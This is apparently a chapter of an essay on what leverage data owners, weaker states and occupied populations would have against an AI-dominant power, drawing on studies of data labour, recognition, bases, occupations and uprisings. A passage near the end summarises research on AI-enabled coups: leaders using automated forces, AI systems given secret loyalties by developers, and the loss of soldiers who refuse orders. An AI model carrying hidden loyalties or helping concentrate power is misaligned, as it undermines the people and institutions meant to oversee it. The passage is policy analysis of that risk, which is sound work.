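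Te Hiku kept its recordings and gained money and a useful product, which is more than most owners of data have managed. But it could not stop others from training on Māori speech. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition system trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, including more than 1,300 hours labeled as Māori. Te Hiku objected that nobody had asked Māori for permission, but it had no way to make OpenAI remove the recordings.

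### Data workers in Kenya

Kenyans who label data have had less success. In 2021 and 2022, workers at the outsourcing company Sama read and labeled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to train ChatGPT to avoid such material. Time magazine reported that they took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. In May 2023, more than 150 workers who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union. Others founded the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for proper contracts, better pay and mental health care.

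The workers have had some success in court. More than 180 moderators sued Meta and its contractors over their dismissal, and in September 2024 a Kenyan appeal court ruled that the case could go ahead in Kenya. But the companies could move the work elsewhere. Meta's moderation work moved to Ghana, and in March 2024 Remotasks, a labeling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, shut out its Kenyan workers with little warning. The workers had gained publicity by the end of 2025 but still had no industry-wide agreement on pay.

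### National rules that keep data at home

Governments can do more because they can close a market. In 2018 India's central bank ordered payment companies to store data on Indian payments only in India. In July 2021 it barred Mastercard, which had not complied, from adding new customers there. It lifted the ban eleven months later, after the company complied. India had leverage because Mastercard did not want to lose Indian customers. The order gave Indian regulators easier access to the records, but it did not give India a share of what companies earned from the data.

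A rule that data must be stored inside a country does not necessarily stop a company from learning from that data. The company may be able to train a model on servers there and take only the finished model abroad.

China has stricter rules, which made Tesla's driver-assistance system worse but did not prevent its release there. Tesla needed video of Chinese roads to train the system. In January 2025 Elon Musk said that China would not let Tesla send its video abroad, while the American government would not let it train the system in China. Tesla used public videos of Chinese streets and a simulator instead. It released the system in China the next month, and drivers soon reported that it strayed into bus lanes and broke other traffic rules.

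Weaker countries may have to trade such rules away. In July 2025 Indonesia agreed to make it easier to transfer personal data to the United States, as part of a deal that set the American tariff on its goods at 19 percent instead of the threatened 32 percent.

### Authors and publishers

In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a US lawsuit brought by authors over pirated copies of their books. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully purchased books was legal, so the payment was for the piracy. The settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office, which excluded many foreign authors.

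Publishers also sell licenses, but *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that publishers may have little bargaining power if AI companies can do without a license.

### Why a data strike is weaker than a labor strike

People who stop supplying data have less immediate leverage than clerks who go on strike, because everything they supplied earlier remains in use. They have to wait until it is out of date, which could take a few months for data on prices or traffic and decades for data on grammar.

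A data strike is also much easier to break. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) point out that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price toward zero. They want information producers to bargain through organizations that represent large groups. That might work for journalists or scientists whose new work a company needs every week.

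A whole people would find it harder to withhold recordings of its language, because a small minority could supply enough of them. The 2,500 people who read for Te Hiku were equivalent to little more than 1 percent of New Zealand's Māori speakers, but their recordings were enough to build a speech recognition system for everyone. A foreign company could likewise ignore a refusal by 99 percent of a language's speakers if the other 1 percent sold it recordings. By contrast, if a tenth of the clerks in a colony kept working while the rest refused, they could do only about a tenth of the work.

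A power may not need even that 1 percent to agree. Satellites photograph fields and roads without permission, and phones and street cameras record people who have never heard of the company that will use the data. Some companies have changed their terms of service to require customers to allow training on their data. Customers who object can leave, but leaving gets harder once their work or medical care depends on the product.

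Seizing anything online or visible from the street costs almost nothing, so under the smallest-cost rule its owners can get almost nothing for it. What people keep to themselves, such as whom they trust or where they have hidden food, costs more to collect. But that knowledge would mainly be useful to a power that wanted to rule them.

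## What surveys, votes and disputes over bases show about recognition

Even a country with no ore, few customers and little useful data can refuse to accept what a stronger state does. Its government can call an annexation unlawful, vote against it at the United Nations, or close its airfields to the stronger state's planes. Such refusals have often cost strong states money and delayed them, but have seldom forced one to give up something it badly wanted. An AI-dominant power would have even less reason to care about them, unless its own voters cared.

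A dominant power might want three kinds of acceptance. Other governments can recognize its acts as lawful. People abroad can see it as legitimate, meaning that they obey it willingly because they think it has a right to give orders. And its own citizens can approve of what it does abroad. A state can have one without the others. Most Russians approved of the annexation of Crimea in 2014, but few governments recognized it.

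### Why consent makes rule cheaper

In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), the political scientist Ian Hurd distinguishes three reasons for obeying a rule: fear of punishment, self-interest, and the belief that the rule is legitimate. A ruler who relies on fear has to spend heavily on surveillance and enforcement, and people disobey when nobody is looking. Each use of force also causes resentment, which makes people less likely to obey without force next time. Legitimacy costs more to build but saves money later because people follow the rules voluntarily. Hurd adds that coercion works badly for any task that needs creativity or enthusiasm.

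David Lake applies a similar idea to relations between countries. In *Regional hierarchy* (Lake, 2009), authority rests on an exchange between a dominant state and the citizens of a subordinate one, who accept its authority in return for order. In a statistical study, Lake found that subordinate states spend a significantly smaller share of their economies on defense than other states. He concludes that they trade some sovereignty for protection.

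*Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* warns that accounts based on consent can idealize such relationships by neglecting threats and inducements. Low defense spending is ambiguous evidence of consent. A country might also spend little because its powerful neighbor forbids it to arm, or because it has no hope of defending itself.

Realists, who think states act mainly on power and security, go further and argue that approval follows power. In their view, weak states call an order legitimate once they have given up hope of changing it. Hurd concedes that many governments people now accept began with coercion, perhaps including every modern liberal democracy. He replies that a relationship works differently once people accept it, however it began. He also admits that nobody can prove why a government complied with a rule, because fear, self-interest and belief can all lead to the same behavior.

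Automation would reduce the value of consent even if Hurd is right. Suppose it costs 50 a year to control a province by force and 10 with the consent of its people. The ruler should be willing to give up as much as 40 a year to get their consent. If machines cut the two costs to 5 and 1, consent is worth only 4. A ruler also has less need for enthusiastic subjects when machines do the work.

### Foreign opinion and the Iraq war

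The United States still asks other governments for help, and public opinion affects whether they give it. *In Search of Soft Power* (Goldsmith and Horiuchi, 2012) covers 58 countries in 2003, the year the United States invaded Iraq. It uses polls that asked people whether American foreign policy had a positive or negative effect on their country, and subtracts the negative share from the positive one. It then looks at three things the American government wanted that year: troops for Iraq, agreements not to hand Americans over to the International Criminal Court, and votes at the UN.

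The table compares a country where opinion is fairly hostile (one standard deviation below the average) with one where it is fairly friendly (one standard deviation above). It holds eleven other factors constant, including alliances, trade, aid and income.

| What the United States wanted in 2003 | Hostile public | Friendly public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of sending troops to Iraq | 0.2% | 64.1% |
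| Chance of an immunity agreement in force | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Share of important UN votes cast with the United States | 47.5% | 55.8% |

Goldsmith and Horiuchi attribute the difference to how much the public cared about each issue. Newspapers outside the United States published about ten times as many articles on the Iraq war as on the court, so a leader who sent troops against the public's wishes took a much larger political risk.

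The estimate for troops is probably too large. Fitting a model with twelve variables to only 58 countries can produce extreme results, and without the other eleven variables the rise is from about 20 to 57 percent. That is still a big difference, but governments could defy their voters. Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands all sent troops even though their publics' opinion of American policy was well below average.

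*People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 42,151 people in 36 countries, conducted between February and May 2026. In the 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since 2023, the median share with a favorable view of the United States fell from 58 percent in 2023 to 36 percent in 2026, while the median for China rose from 32 to 46 percent. People rated China above the United States in 25 of the 36 countries and the United States above China in six (Pew Research Center, 2026).

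The interviews overlapped with the start of the war on Iran (Michigan Public, 2026), so some of the latest drop may be temporary. But the American rating had already fallen ten points between 2023 and 2025. In *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability. What Happened?*, Huang sees the change as more a decline in American appeal than a Chinese surge, which fits the numbers.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the simplest realist view, because America's lead in AI did not shrink as its popularity fell. Realists can point out that behavior changed much less than opinion. European governments accepted American tariffs in 2025 while their citizens were turning against the United States. Four of the six countries that still prefer the United States are India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea, all of which have reason to fear China or North Korea. They would have less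 reason to value American protection if China were no longer a serious rival.

### What voters at home want to hear

Foreign approval can also matter because it reassures the powerful state's own citizens. Researchers test this by describing an imaginary military operation to people and randomly varying who supports it. Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues did this in *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (2011), asking Americans about sending troops to East Timor. Endorsement by international institutions raised support among people who valued the institution and among those who lacked confidence in the president.

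*Unpacking the Cues* (Grieco, Matsumura and Tago, 2020) tested this again in December 2017 with 2,017 Americans recruited online. They read that President Trump had proposed a safe zone in Syria that would need 20,000 personnel and might lead to 100 deaths. Some also read that the UN Security Council, NATO or both supported it. Backing from both raised the estimated chance of approval by about 25 percentage points among people with moderate confidence in Trump. Among those with complete confidence or none, the increase was only 7 or 8 points and could have been due to chance. More than half the sample had no confidence in him. This contradicts the earlier finding that distrustful people respond most, and suggests that foreign approval does little to persuade citizens who have made up their minds about their leader.

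The volunteers were not a representative sample, but more extensive evidence confirms that endorsements matter. In *Social Cues*, Chu (2025) reports surveys and experiments in the United States, Japan and Egypt. NATO's approval of a humanitarian war raised American and Japanese support for it, and adding the Security Council's approval made little difference. Egyptians responded more to the Arab League. Chu argues that people look to countries they consider similar to their own. A democratic AI-dominant power might therefore satisfy its voters with the approval of a few friendly democracies, which would give the rest of the world little leverage.

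The people subject to an intervention may also have some influence. In *A Matter of Principle* (Dill, Myers and Schubiger, 2026), 3,360 Americans each judged ten versions of a plan to rescue a minority, the Braam, from ethnic cleansing in an invented country. Respondents were 19 percentage points more likely to choose a plan when almost all the Braam wanted the intervention than when almost none did. Raising the chance of success from 50 to 95 percent had the same effect. The prospect of 2,000 civilian deaths among the Braam reduced support by 24 points. Consent still affected choices when nobody was expected to die, so respondents were not simply treating it as a sign that the operation would go well.

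This is encouraging for outside populations, but the experiment told respondents what the Braam wanted. In real wars, leaders often make up what the local population wants. Before the invasion of Iraq, Vice President Dick Cheney predicted that Iraqis would greet Americans as liberators, and Trump has said that Canadians and Greenlanders would welcome annexation. People who want to use their refusal as leverage therefore need a way to make it known, such as elections, independent polls or a free press. It is also unclear whether Americans would care as much about consent if the purpose were to take a mine.

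Officials may take foreign approval more seriously than voters do. *Multilateralism and the Use of Force* ran the same experiment on American foreign policy elites and a representative sample of the public, and found that the elites responded more to foreign approval. But Maxey, writing about the legacy of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, thinks the main problem for American democracy is that elites misuse or bypass public consent.

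### Refusing bases and airspace

Disputes over military bases show the consequences of a refusal, which surveys don't measure. In early 2003 the United States wanted to send about 62,000 troops through Turkey to open a northern front in Iraq. Turkey's leaders were willing, partly because they expected $26 billion in financial support, according to Goldsmith and Horiuchi. But 66 percent of Turks thought American policy harmed their country, and members of parliament received hundreds of text messages a day urging them to vote no. On March 1, 264 members voted for the plan and 250 against, but 19 abstentions left it just short of the majority it needed.

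American ships carrying a division's equipment had been waiting off the Turkish coast and had to sail to Kuwait instead. The United States parachuted a smaller force into northern Iraq and still captured Baghdad within three weeks of invading. Donald Rumsfeld, the American defense secretary, later argued that the missing northern front had let many Iraqi fighters escape and join the insurgency. If he was right, Turkey's refusal seriously harmed the American war effort, but he also had a reason to blame somebody else. Turkey lost most of the promised money and its chance to send troops into northern Iraq with American agreement.

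Niger, a much poorer country than Turkey, removed all American forces. The United States had about 1,000 troops there and had spent around $110 million on a drone base at Agadez, which it used to watch armed groups across the Sahara and the Sahel. Niger's army seized power in July 2023. The new government canceled the military agreement in March 2024, after American officials had criticized its ties with Russia and Iran, and the last American troops left that September. The United States lost its best means of monitoring the region and began to look for other sites in West Africa. Niger lost American intelligence and training, and turned to Russian instructors while attacks by armed groups continued.

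Several countries refused to help with the war on Iran. In January 2026 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said they would not let anyone use their territory or airspace to attack Iran. When the war began on February 28, Iran fired at both anyway. Britain at first kept its bases out of the attack, then allowed the United States to use them against Iranian missile sites. In Spain, favorable views of the United States had fallen from 55 percent in 2023 to 30 percent. Spain barred the use of two bases on its territory and later closed its airspace to planes involved in the war. The United States moved refueling aircraft out of Spain. Trump threatened to end all trade with Spain, which would have been difficult because the European Union trades as a single bloc.

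These refusals made wars slower and more awkward to fight but didn't prevent any, and the United States could usually find another host. Under the smallest-cost rule, a country that offers a base can get no more for it than it would cost to use the next-best site, and a power with many allies has many sites to choose from. Niger's base was more valuable because there were few good substitutes near the places the United States watched from it.

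Long-range weapons reduce the need for bases. In June 2025 American bombers flew from Missouri to Iran and back without landing, a trip of about 37 hours. But they had to refuel in the air several times, and the tankers needed airfields closer to the route.

Even uncrewed aircraft lose time to travel. A surveillance drone that flies at 300 kilometers an hour and can stay up for 24 hours would spend a little over 3 hours flying to and from a target 500 kilometers from its base, leaving almost 21 hours to watch it. If the base were 3,000 kilometers away, the drone would spend 20 hours traveling and have only 4 left. Keeping the same watch from the distant base would therefore take about five times as many drones. That is a serious expense today, but it might be minor for an AI-dominant power whose robots built drones cheaply. Satellites, submarines and ships could also do some of the same work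 without anyone's permission.

To occupy a country, a power would still need land nearby for ports and depots to handle heavy equipment and fuel. If a neighboring country refused to host them, the power might seize that land too, since it would already be planning to take territory by force.

### The Chagos Islands

The best-known legal dispute over a base concerns the Chagos Islands, in the middle of the Indian Ocean. In the 1960s the United States wanted a base on the largest island, Diego Garcia, without depending on a newly independent government. Britain separated the islands from Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent, and made them a new colony. Britain then let the United States use them for an initial fifty years.

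Between 1,500 and 2,000 people lived on the Chagos Islands, most of them descendants of enslaved Africans and Indian laborers who had worked on the coconut plantations. Britain stopped many from returning after visits to Mauritius, closed the plantations, and removed the last inhabitants by 1973. British officials privately agreed to describe the islanders as temporary workers, because the UN Charter gave Britain duties toward the permanent population of a colony. So the officials cared enough about recognition to lie about the islanders' status, but they still removed the islanders.

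For decades the islanders fought mainly in the British courts. They won a judgment in 2000 that let them return to the outer islands, but in 2004 the government used royal powers to ban them again. Britain's highest court upheld the ban in 2008 by three votes to two.

Mauritius had more success because, as a state, it could take the matter to the UN. In 2017 it persuaded the General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion. In February 2019 the judges advised, by thirteen votes to one, that Britain had separated the islands unlawfully and must end its administration of them as soon as possible. In May the General Assembly voted 116 to 6, with 56 abstentions, that Britain should leave within six months. Only the United States, Australia, Hungary, Israel and the Maldives voted with Britain.

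Britain ignored the deadline, since neither the opinion nor the vote was binding. But it began negotiating in 2022, partly because it feared that a later, binding judgment could interfere with the base. In May 2025 the two governments signed a treaty that gave Mauritius sovereignty over all the islands and let Britain keep control of Diego Garcia for 99 years. It allowed Mauritius to resettle people on the other islands but not on Diego Garcia, where most of the islanders had lived.

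| Year | Who received it | Payment or benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Government of Mauritius | £3 million for giving up the islands |
| 1966 | British government | $14 million off the cost of American missiles |
| 1973 | Government of Mauritius | £650,000 to resettle islanders, paid out to them years later |
| 1982 | Islanders in Mauritius | £4 million, for which most had to give up further claims |
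| 2025 treaty | Government of Mauritius | An average of £101 million a year for 99 years |
| 2025 treaty | Fund for islanders, run by Mauritius | £40 million |

At 2025 prices, the treaty's annual payments would total about £10 billion, roughly 250 times the islanders' fund. The islanders had no seat at the negotiations. Some islanders living in Mauritius supported the treaty as their best chance of going home, while many in Britain opposed it because they did not want Mauritius to govern the islands or decide who could return.

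The American government welcomed the treaty when Britain signed it. In January 2026, during the dispute over Greenland, Trump called the treaty "an act of great stupidity." Britain also needed American agreement to change the 1966 accord on the base, which said the islands would remain British. In April the British government set aside the bill it needed to ratify the treaty, and the islands stayed under British administration.

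The 116 votes at the UN helped bring Britain to a settlement, but one American president was able to delay it. Britain cares about its reputation for obeying international law because it relies on that law and on its allies for much of its security. The United States also voted against Mauritius in 2019 and lost nothing by doing so.

### The norm against conquest

The largest claim made for recognition is that it has made countries safer from conquest. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted 207 states that had existed since 1816. Of these, 66 had died, meaning they had formally lost control of their foreign policy to another state. About 50 of those deaths were violent, almost all of them before 1945. Fazal attributes the decline to a norm against conquest, which the United States promoted and helped enforce after the Second World War. When Iraq annexed Kuwait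 in 1990, for example, an American-led coalition restored Kuwait's independence within seven months.

Other changes could have had the same effect. Nuclear weapons made wars between great powers more dangerous, nationalism made foreign rule harder to maintain, and trade gave states another way to get raw materials. Dan Altman argued in 2020 that conquest had changed more than it had declined, since states still seized small, lightly defended areas and hoped nobody would fight to recover them. Fazal herself found that states often replaced a foreign government when they might once have annexed the country. The norm therefore protects a country's existence better than its independence. In 2026, for example, the United States took control of Venezuela's oil sales without annexing the country.

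The norm has also depended on a strong state willing to defend it. If that state began seizing territory and no other could oppose it, the remaining governments could do little except refuse to recognize its conquests.

Refusing recognition has a mixed record. Japan conquered Manchuria in 1931 and set up a state there called Manchukuo. The United States announced in January 1932 that it would not recognize the change, and the League of Nations condemned Japan a year later by 42 votes to 1. Japan responded by leaving the League. Foreign companies kept trading with Manchukuo, and Japan held it until the Soviet army invaded in 1945.

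Annexing Crimea has hurt Russia somewhat more. In March 2014 the General Assembly declared the annexation invalid by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. Western governments banned investment there, and Russia has had to subsidize the region heavily. Even Russia's largest bank, the state-controlled Sberbank, stayed out of Crimea until 2023 for fear of sanctions. Still, Russia kept the peninsula and used it as a base for its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Sanctions did most of the economic damage, and governments can impose them only if the conqueror wants to buy from them or sell to them.

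Nonrecognition has been most useful when the balance of power later changed. The United States never recognized the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and all three kept diplomats in Washington for half a century. When the Soviet Union fell apart in 1991, they could reclaim their independence as existing states. Likewise, China recovered Manchuria without having to dispute the legality of Manchukuo. An outside population that expected an AI-dominant power to weaken one day could preserve its claims in the same way, though the power might never weaken if its lead kept growing.

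### What recognition is worth to a power with no equal

Recognition from weaker states has a price today. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rises by an average of 59 percent while it holds a temporary seat on the Security Council. The increase is larger in years of important diplomatic events, and aid falls again when the country leaves the council. Governments can also punish votes. After Yemen voted in 1990 against using force to expel Iraq from Kuwait, the United States cut off about $70 million a year in aid to the country.

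Governments receive both the money and the punishment. They can also trade their recognition of a claim to somebody else's territory. In December 2020 the United States recognized Morocco's claim to Western Sahara as part of a deal in which Morocco established relations with Israel. The Sahrawis, the people of the territory, were not party to the deal and received nothing.

Competition between great powers helps keep these prices up, as it once did for the Native nations around the Great Lakes. A dominant power without a rival might still pay to stop weaker states from uniting against it, to keep its allies content, or to sell goods from land it had seized, though those sales would matter little if it were self-sufficient.

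Democracies and autocracies both try to look legitimate. Russia staged a referendum in Crimea before annexing it, and in surveys, Chinese citizens, like Brazilians, are more willing to support a war that the UN has approved. Goldsmith and Horiuchi found no significant difference between democracies and other governments in how much public opinion affected their help for the United States, although 58 countries are too few to rule one out. The two kinds of government differ more clearly in what happens when citizens disapprove. An autocrat can censor news of foreign objections and arrest protesters, while an elected leader may lose office.

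Outsiders would therefore have more reason to appeal to voters if the dominant power were a democracy. Foreign objections seem to affect voters most when they come from countries the voters admire, and when voters are still undecided about their own leader. Even then, voters need the power to remove that leader, and automation could weaken that power.

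## What records of occupations and uprisings show about the cost of resistance

Refusing a base or a vote at the UN makes conquest less convenient, but people in the conquered country can do more by striking, hiding food, wrecking railways or shooting at patrols. If such resistance would make a country too expensive to hold, a power that counts its costs will stay out. Yet the best-documented occupation of an industrial country yielded more than it cost, although by the 1990s many scholars assumed that a modern, nationalistic population would always make occupation a net loss.

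### German-occupied France

Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) examines five occupations of industrial societies, including Nazi rule in Western Europe, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He concludes that ruthless invaders can profit from conquest by crushing opposition and forcing the defeated to collaborate. Economic development makes this easier, he argues, because a rich country has more to take and people who no longer grow their own food must work for whoever controls the jobs and rations. He blames the poor returns from the early months of the Ruhr occupation on the occupiers' lack of ruthlessness.

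France is the clearest example of a profitable conquest. After its surrender in June 1940, Germany charged it 20 million marks a day for the cost of the occupation, far more than the occupation actually cost. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, compare the payments with French output:

| Year | Payments to Germany (billions of francs) | Share of French output |
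|---|---|---|
| 1940 (from June) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (until the liberation) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

The shares are somewhat too high because official output figures leave out a large black market. Even so, after adjusting for inflation, France paid 111 percent of its 1939 output in about four years. Germany's reparations between 1923 and 1931 came to 83 percent of one year's output, and Germany borrowed more from abroad than it paid. Occhino and colleagues also cite the historian Alan Milward's estimate that the occupied countries together gave Germany 40 percent as much revenue as its own taxpayers did. France supplied 42 percent of that, adding about a sixth to what Germany raised at home.

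The Germans left nearly all of the collecting to the French government at Vichy. Germany fixed an exchange rate that overvalued the mark by half or more, and the Bank of France credited francs to a German account, which German agencies spent on French goods. Vichy raised about 30 percent of the money from taxes, borrowed 36 percent and covered the rest by creating money. To limit inflation, it froze wages, rationed goods and pressed banks to buy its bonds. French officials cooperated partly because they expected direct German rule to be worse, and partly because some hoped for a good place in a German-led Europe.

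This arrangement relied on French tax inspectors, bank clerks and factory workers. *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (2008), a later version of the study by Occhino and colleagues, concludes that the payments were probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact," according to The Wilson Quarterly (2008). Germany was far more brutal in the conquered Slavic countries, which it planned to destroy.

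French resistance seems to have reduced production for the Germans only slightly. Liberman attributes the fall in French output mainly to shortages of raw materials. Resistance grew when Germany began to take French workers. In 1942 Vichy tried to avoid a draft by offering three volunteers for every prisoner of war the Germans sent home. Too few people volunteered, and in February 1943 Vichy introduced compulsory labor service, which drove many young men to join the resistance. By that autumn about 1.4 million French people were working in Germany, including prisoners of war. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, then protected workers at selected French factories from the draft because he needed what they made.

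An AI-dominant power could copy Germany's method in occupied France and use software for much of the work that Vichy's clerks did. But Germany used that method because it was short of workers and factories. A fully automated power might find little worth taking from a country like France except its land.

### Conquest of a knowledge economy

In *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Brooks accepts Liberman's point that occupied people do not always resist, but doubts that conquest is still profitable. He points out that Liberman could study only countries that an invader had managed to conquer and exploit. France fell in six weeks, and the weaknesses that made it easy to defeat may also have made it easy to control. Britain, which Germany failed to invade, might have been much harder to exploit.

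Brooks also thinks Liberman's only case from after 1945, the Soviet empire, counts against Liberman's argument. The Soviet Union took a great deal from East Germany after the war but later paid heavily to keep its allies quiet. In 1988 a report put the subsidy to Eastern Europe at $17 billion a year, which shocked the Soviet premier. Liberman replies that the allies' armies were worth more than the subsidies, but Czech or Polish soldiers may well not have fought hard for Moscow.

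Brooks mainly argues that rich economies have become harder to seize. Companies now spread production across many countries and depend on foreign partners, so an invader may capture only one stage of it, as the Dutch government found when it took control of Nexperia. Skilled people can flee, and advanced machines lose much of their value without workers who know how to run them. Investors also hesitate to finance risky new ideas under a conqueror, because no parliament or court can stop him from confiscating the profits.

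AI would weaken most of these obstacles. A conqueror whose machines needed no trained operators could run a captured factory or ship it home. It could also let the engineers leave if AI did its research. But it would have less reason to want the factory, since it could build its own.

### The record of unarmed uprisings

France under occupation had strikes and sabotage but no general refusal to work. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied how often organized refusal succeeds by assembling data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. They found that 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns had succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the armed ones.

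Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extends the data to 628 campaigns through 2019, of which 565 had ended:

| | Nonviolent | Armed |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failed | 33% | 61% |
| Succeeded, since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

A campaign counts as a success if it brought down the government or won the territory's independence within a year of the campaign's peak. Researchers therefore have to judge what caused each outcome, which is difficult in cases like Indian independence.

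Average success rates for resistance campaigns overstate the chances of a population resisting a foreign power. In their 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan report that nonviolent campaigns did much better than armed ones against a country's own government but only slightly better against foreign occupiers. They found that no nonviolent campaign for secession had succeeded, and fewer than 10 percent of the violent ones had.

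People also choose their methods partly by what they expect to work. Those who expect a government to shoot unarmed crowds may take up guns instead, so armed campaigns may have faced harder opponents than nonviolent ones. Chenoweth reports that nonviolent campaigns still do better after accounting for a government's type, repression and military strength. That is a good reply, but organizers surely know things about their opponents that no data set records.

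Chenoweth attributes the fall in success since 2010 mostly to the movements themselves. The average campaign drew 2.7 percent of the population at its peak in the 1990s, but has drawn 1.3 percent since 2010. Recent movements also rely too much on street demonstrations and neglect general strikes, which disrupt a government more. Governments have become better at infiltrating movements and provoking them into violence, but Chenoweth considers this less important. The two explanations are hard to separate, since people may stay at home because they expect the police to identify them.

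Some evidence suggests that workers make a movement stronger. In "Who Revolts?" (2019), Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig found that opposition movements dominated by industrial workers were especially likely to bring about democracy. Industrial workers can stop production, and they often have unions that can keep a strike going. They are also most numerous in countries with cities, schools and factories, which may themselves help democracy in other ways. But if strikes account for much of this effect, broad automation would remove one of the movement's best means of pressure.

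### Soldiers who refuse

Large crowds rarely defeat an army by force. According to Chenoweth, they win mainly by persuading people to stop carrying out a ruler's orders. In Serbia in 2000, security forces ignored orders to shoot at demonstrators. In South Africa, white business owners came out against apartheid after strikes, boycotts and sanctions. In Sudan in 2019, unions and professional associations stopped cooperating with Omar al-Bashir's government. A larger and more varied movement is more likely to include relatives of police officers and generals.

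Rulers try to choose forces that have no ties to the protesters. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters. The government replaced him and brought in units from other parts of China. A foreign occupier usually starts with soldiers who have few ties to the population, which may be one reason why nonviolent campaigns have had less of an advantage against occupiers. It also means that if machines replaced soldiers, people resisting a foreign power would lose less than citizens resisting their own government.

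Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025) that AI could remove this restraint almost entirely, because a leader with automated forces might need hardly anyone's help to seize power. The danger would be greatest if leaders could make AI systems loyal to them personally, if developers could hide secret loyalties in them, or if a few people had sole access to the most capable systems. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* extends the argument to everyday government, where officials who would have delayed or refused an unlawful order may no longer be there.

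Some people would still have to maintain and direct the machines, but a small group is easier to select for loyalty. If each person had a 1 percent chance of refusing a terrible order, about 100 of 10,000 soldiers would be expected to refuse, and others might follow them. With 50 technicians, there would be about a 60 percent chance that nobody refused.

Engineers could also build machines that refuse some orders. Davidson and his co-authors want governments to require that AI systems obey the law and not assist in a coup. That requirement would protect a dominant power's own citizens far better than it would protect foreigners, since the power's law might allow it to occupy another country. Its machines could still follow the laws of war, and a robot that never panicked might shoot fewer civilians than a frightened soldier would. But foreigners would have no say in the design, and they could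 not win over a robot as crowds have sometimes won over conscripts.

### Armored vehicles and local information

Even perfectly obedient forces have to know whom to fight. In "Rage Against the Machines" (2009), Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Governments won about four in five before the First World War but about two in five afterward. Lyall and Wilson attribute the decline mainly to mechanization, which they measure by the number of soldiers per armored vehicle.

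They argue that an army with many vehicles has fewer soldiers on foot and gets its fuel and spare parts from large bases far from the villages, so its soldiers seldom talk to local people. Local people also see that the soldiers will not take risks to protect them, so they tell the soldiers little. Without good information, the army cannot distinguish insurgents from their neighbors and uses force indiscriminately, which leads more people to join or help the insurgents for protection or revenge. If this is right, an army of robots could do very badly, since it would have even less ordinary contact with civilians.

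MacDonald (2013) argues in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion* that politics changed more than armies did. Nineteenth-century colonial rulers had the backing of determined governments, little interference from other powers, willing local collaborators and the freedom to choose their battles. Their successors faced indifferent publics at home, hostile superpowers and "vanishing collaborators".

This account implies nearly the opposite about AI. A dominant power would face no hostile superpower and would need collaborators less, and its public might care less about a war that killed none of its soldiers. The dominant power could regain several advantages that colonial rulers had in the nineteenth century.

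*Force structure and counterinsurgency outcome* (2021) tests Lyall and Wilson's reasoning on the British campaign in Cyprus from 1955 to 1959. The insurgents, EOKA, wanted the island to unite with Greece. Lyall and Wilson's data rate the British army of the time as highly mechanized overall, but in Cyprus the British had at most about 60 light scout cars, along with almost 31,000 soldiers by the end of 1956 and nearly 5,000 police. EOKA had roughly 300 trained fighters and another 750 people in village groups.

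The British had the kind of force in Cyprus that should have won people's trust, but it didn't. EOKA had infiltrated the police and assassinated Greek Cypriot officers, and many others resigned or stopped investigating. The British then recruited from the Turkish minority, which supplied 60 percent of the police by 1956. Few of these men spoke Greek or knew anyone who might tell them about EOKA. The British got most of their information by means other than winning people over. Cyprus became independent in 1960 without joining Greece, and Britain kept two bases there.

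Cyprus alone cannot overturn a pattern across 286 cases, but it is a serious problem for the explanation, which should have fit it easily. The link between vehicles and harm to civilians is also uncertain. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* reports that American armored units were associated with fewer civilian casualties than units on foot or in lighter vehicles, perhaps because soldiers behind armor have more time to decide whether to shoot. It also cites research by Marius Mehrl on conflicts from 1986 to 2016, which found no significant relationship between mechanization and civilian casualties caused by governments.

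Once the Cypriot police stopped supplying information, they were useless to the British, no matter how many soldiers Britain sent. Local knowledge therefore seems to matter a great deal, and an army can lose it without facing tanks.

### Cameras in place of informers

AI might supply some of this knowledge without informers. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied facial recognition in China, where local police use it to identify people on camera. According to ScienceBlog, the data covered 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts. After unrest in an area, the police bought more facial recognition technology and high-resolution cameras.

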